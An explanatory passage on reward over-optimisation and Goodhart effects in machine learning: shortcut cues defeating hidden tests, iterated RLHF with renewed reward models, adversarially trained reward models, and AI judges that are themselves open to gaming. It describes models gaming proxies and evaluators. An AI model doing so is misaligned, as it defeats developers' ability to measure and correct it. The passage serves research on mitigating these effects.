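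Hiding the test prevents developers from training on its questions, but a model can still score well by using a cue that the hidden questions share with the training data, such as the coloured pixel in Madry's example. Recognising the hospital would also have raised the pneumonia classifiers' scores on a hidden test of X-rays from the same hospitals.

Renewing the measure works better, because a new test or reward model can target the current system's weaknesses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, regularly updating the proxy can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β × d × ln k to the final true score. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, four rounds would add 0.69, and the next four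 would add only another 0.35.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small language models. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, especially when each new reward model was trained on the data from all earlier rounds. For most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

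A worst-case test looks for failures directly, so it is the best fit for a property like robustness, which average accuracy does not measure. It can improve reward models as well as image classifiers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained against adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The strongest version of the adversarial training made the reward model worse on ordinary data, which also tends to happen with robust image classifiers.

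But robust accuracy is also a proxy, and it covers only the changes someone thought to allow. The judge in the reward-model experiment was a proxy too, and *Robustness* warns that AI evaluators are vulnerable to the same attacks and gaming as the systems they assess. Asking people to judge the answers would bring the measure closer to the goal, but developers use reward models because human judging is expensive.
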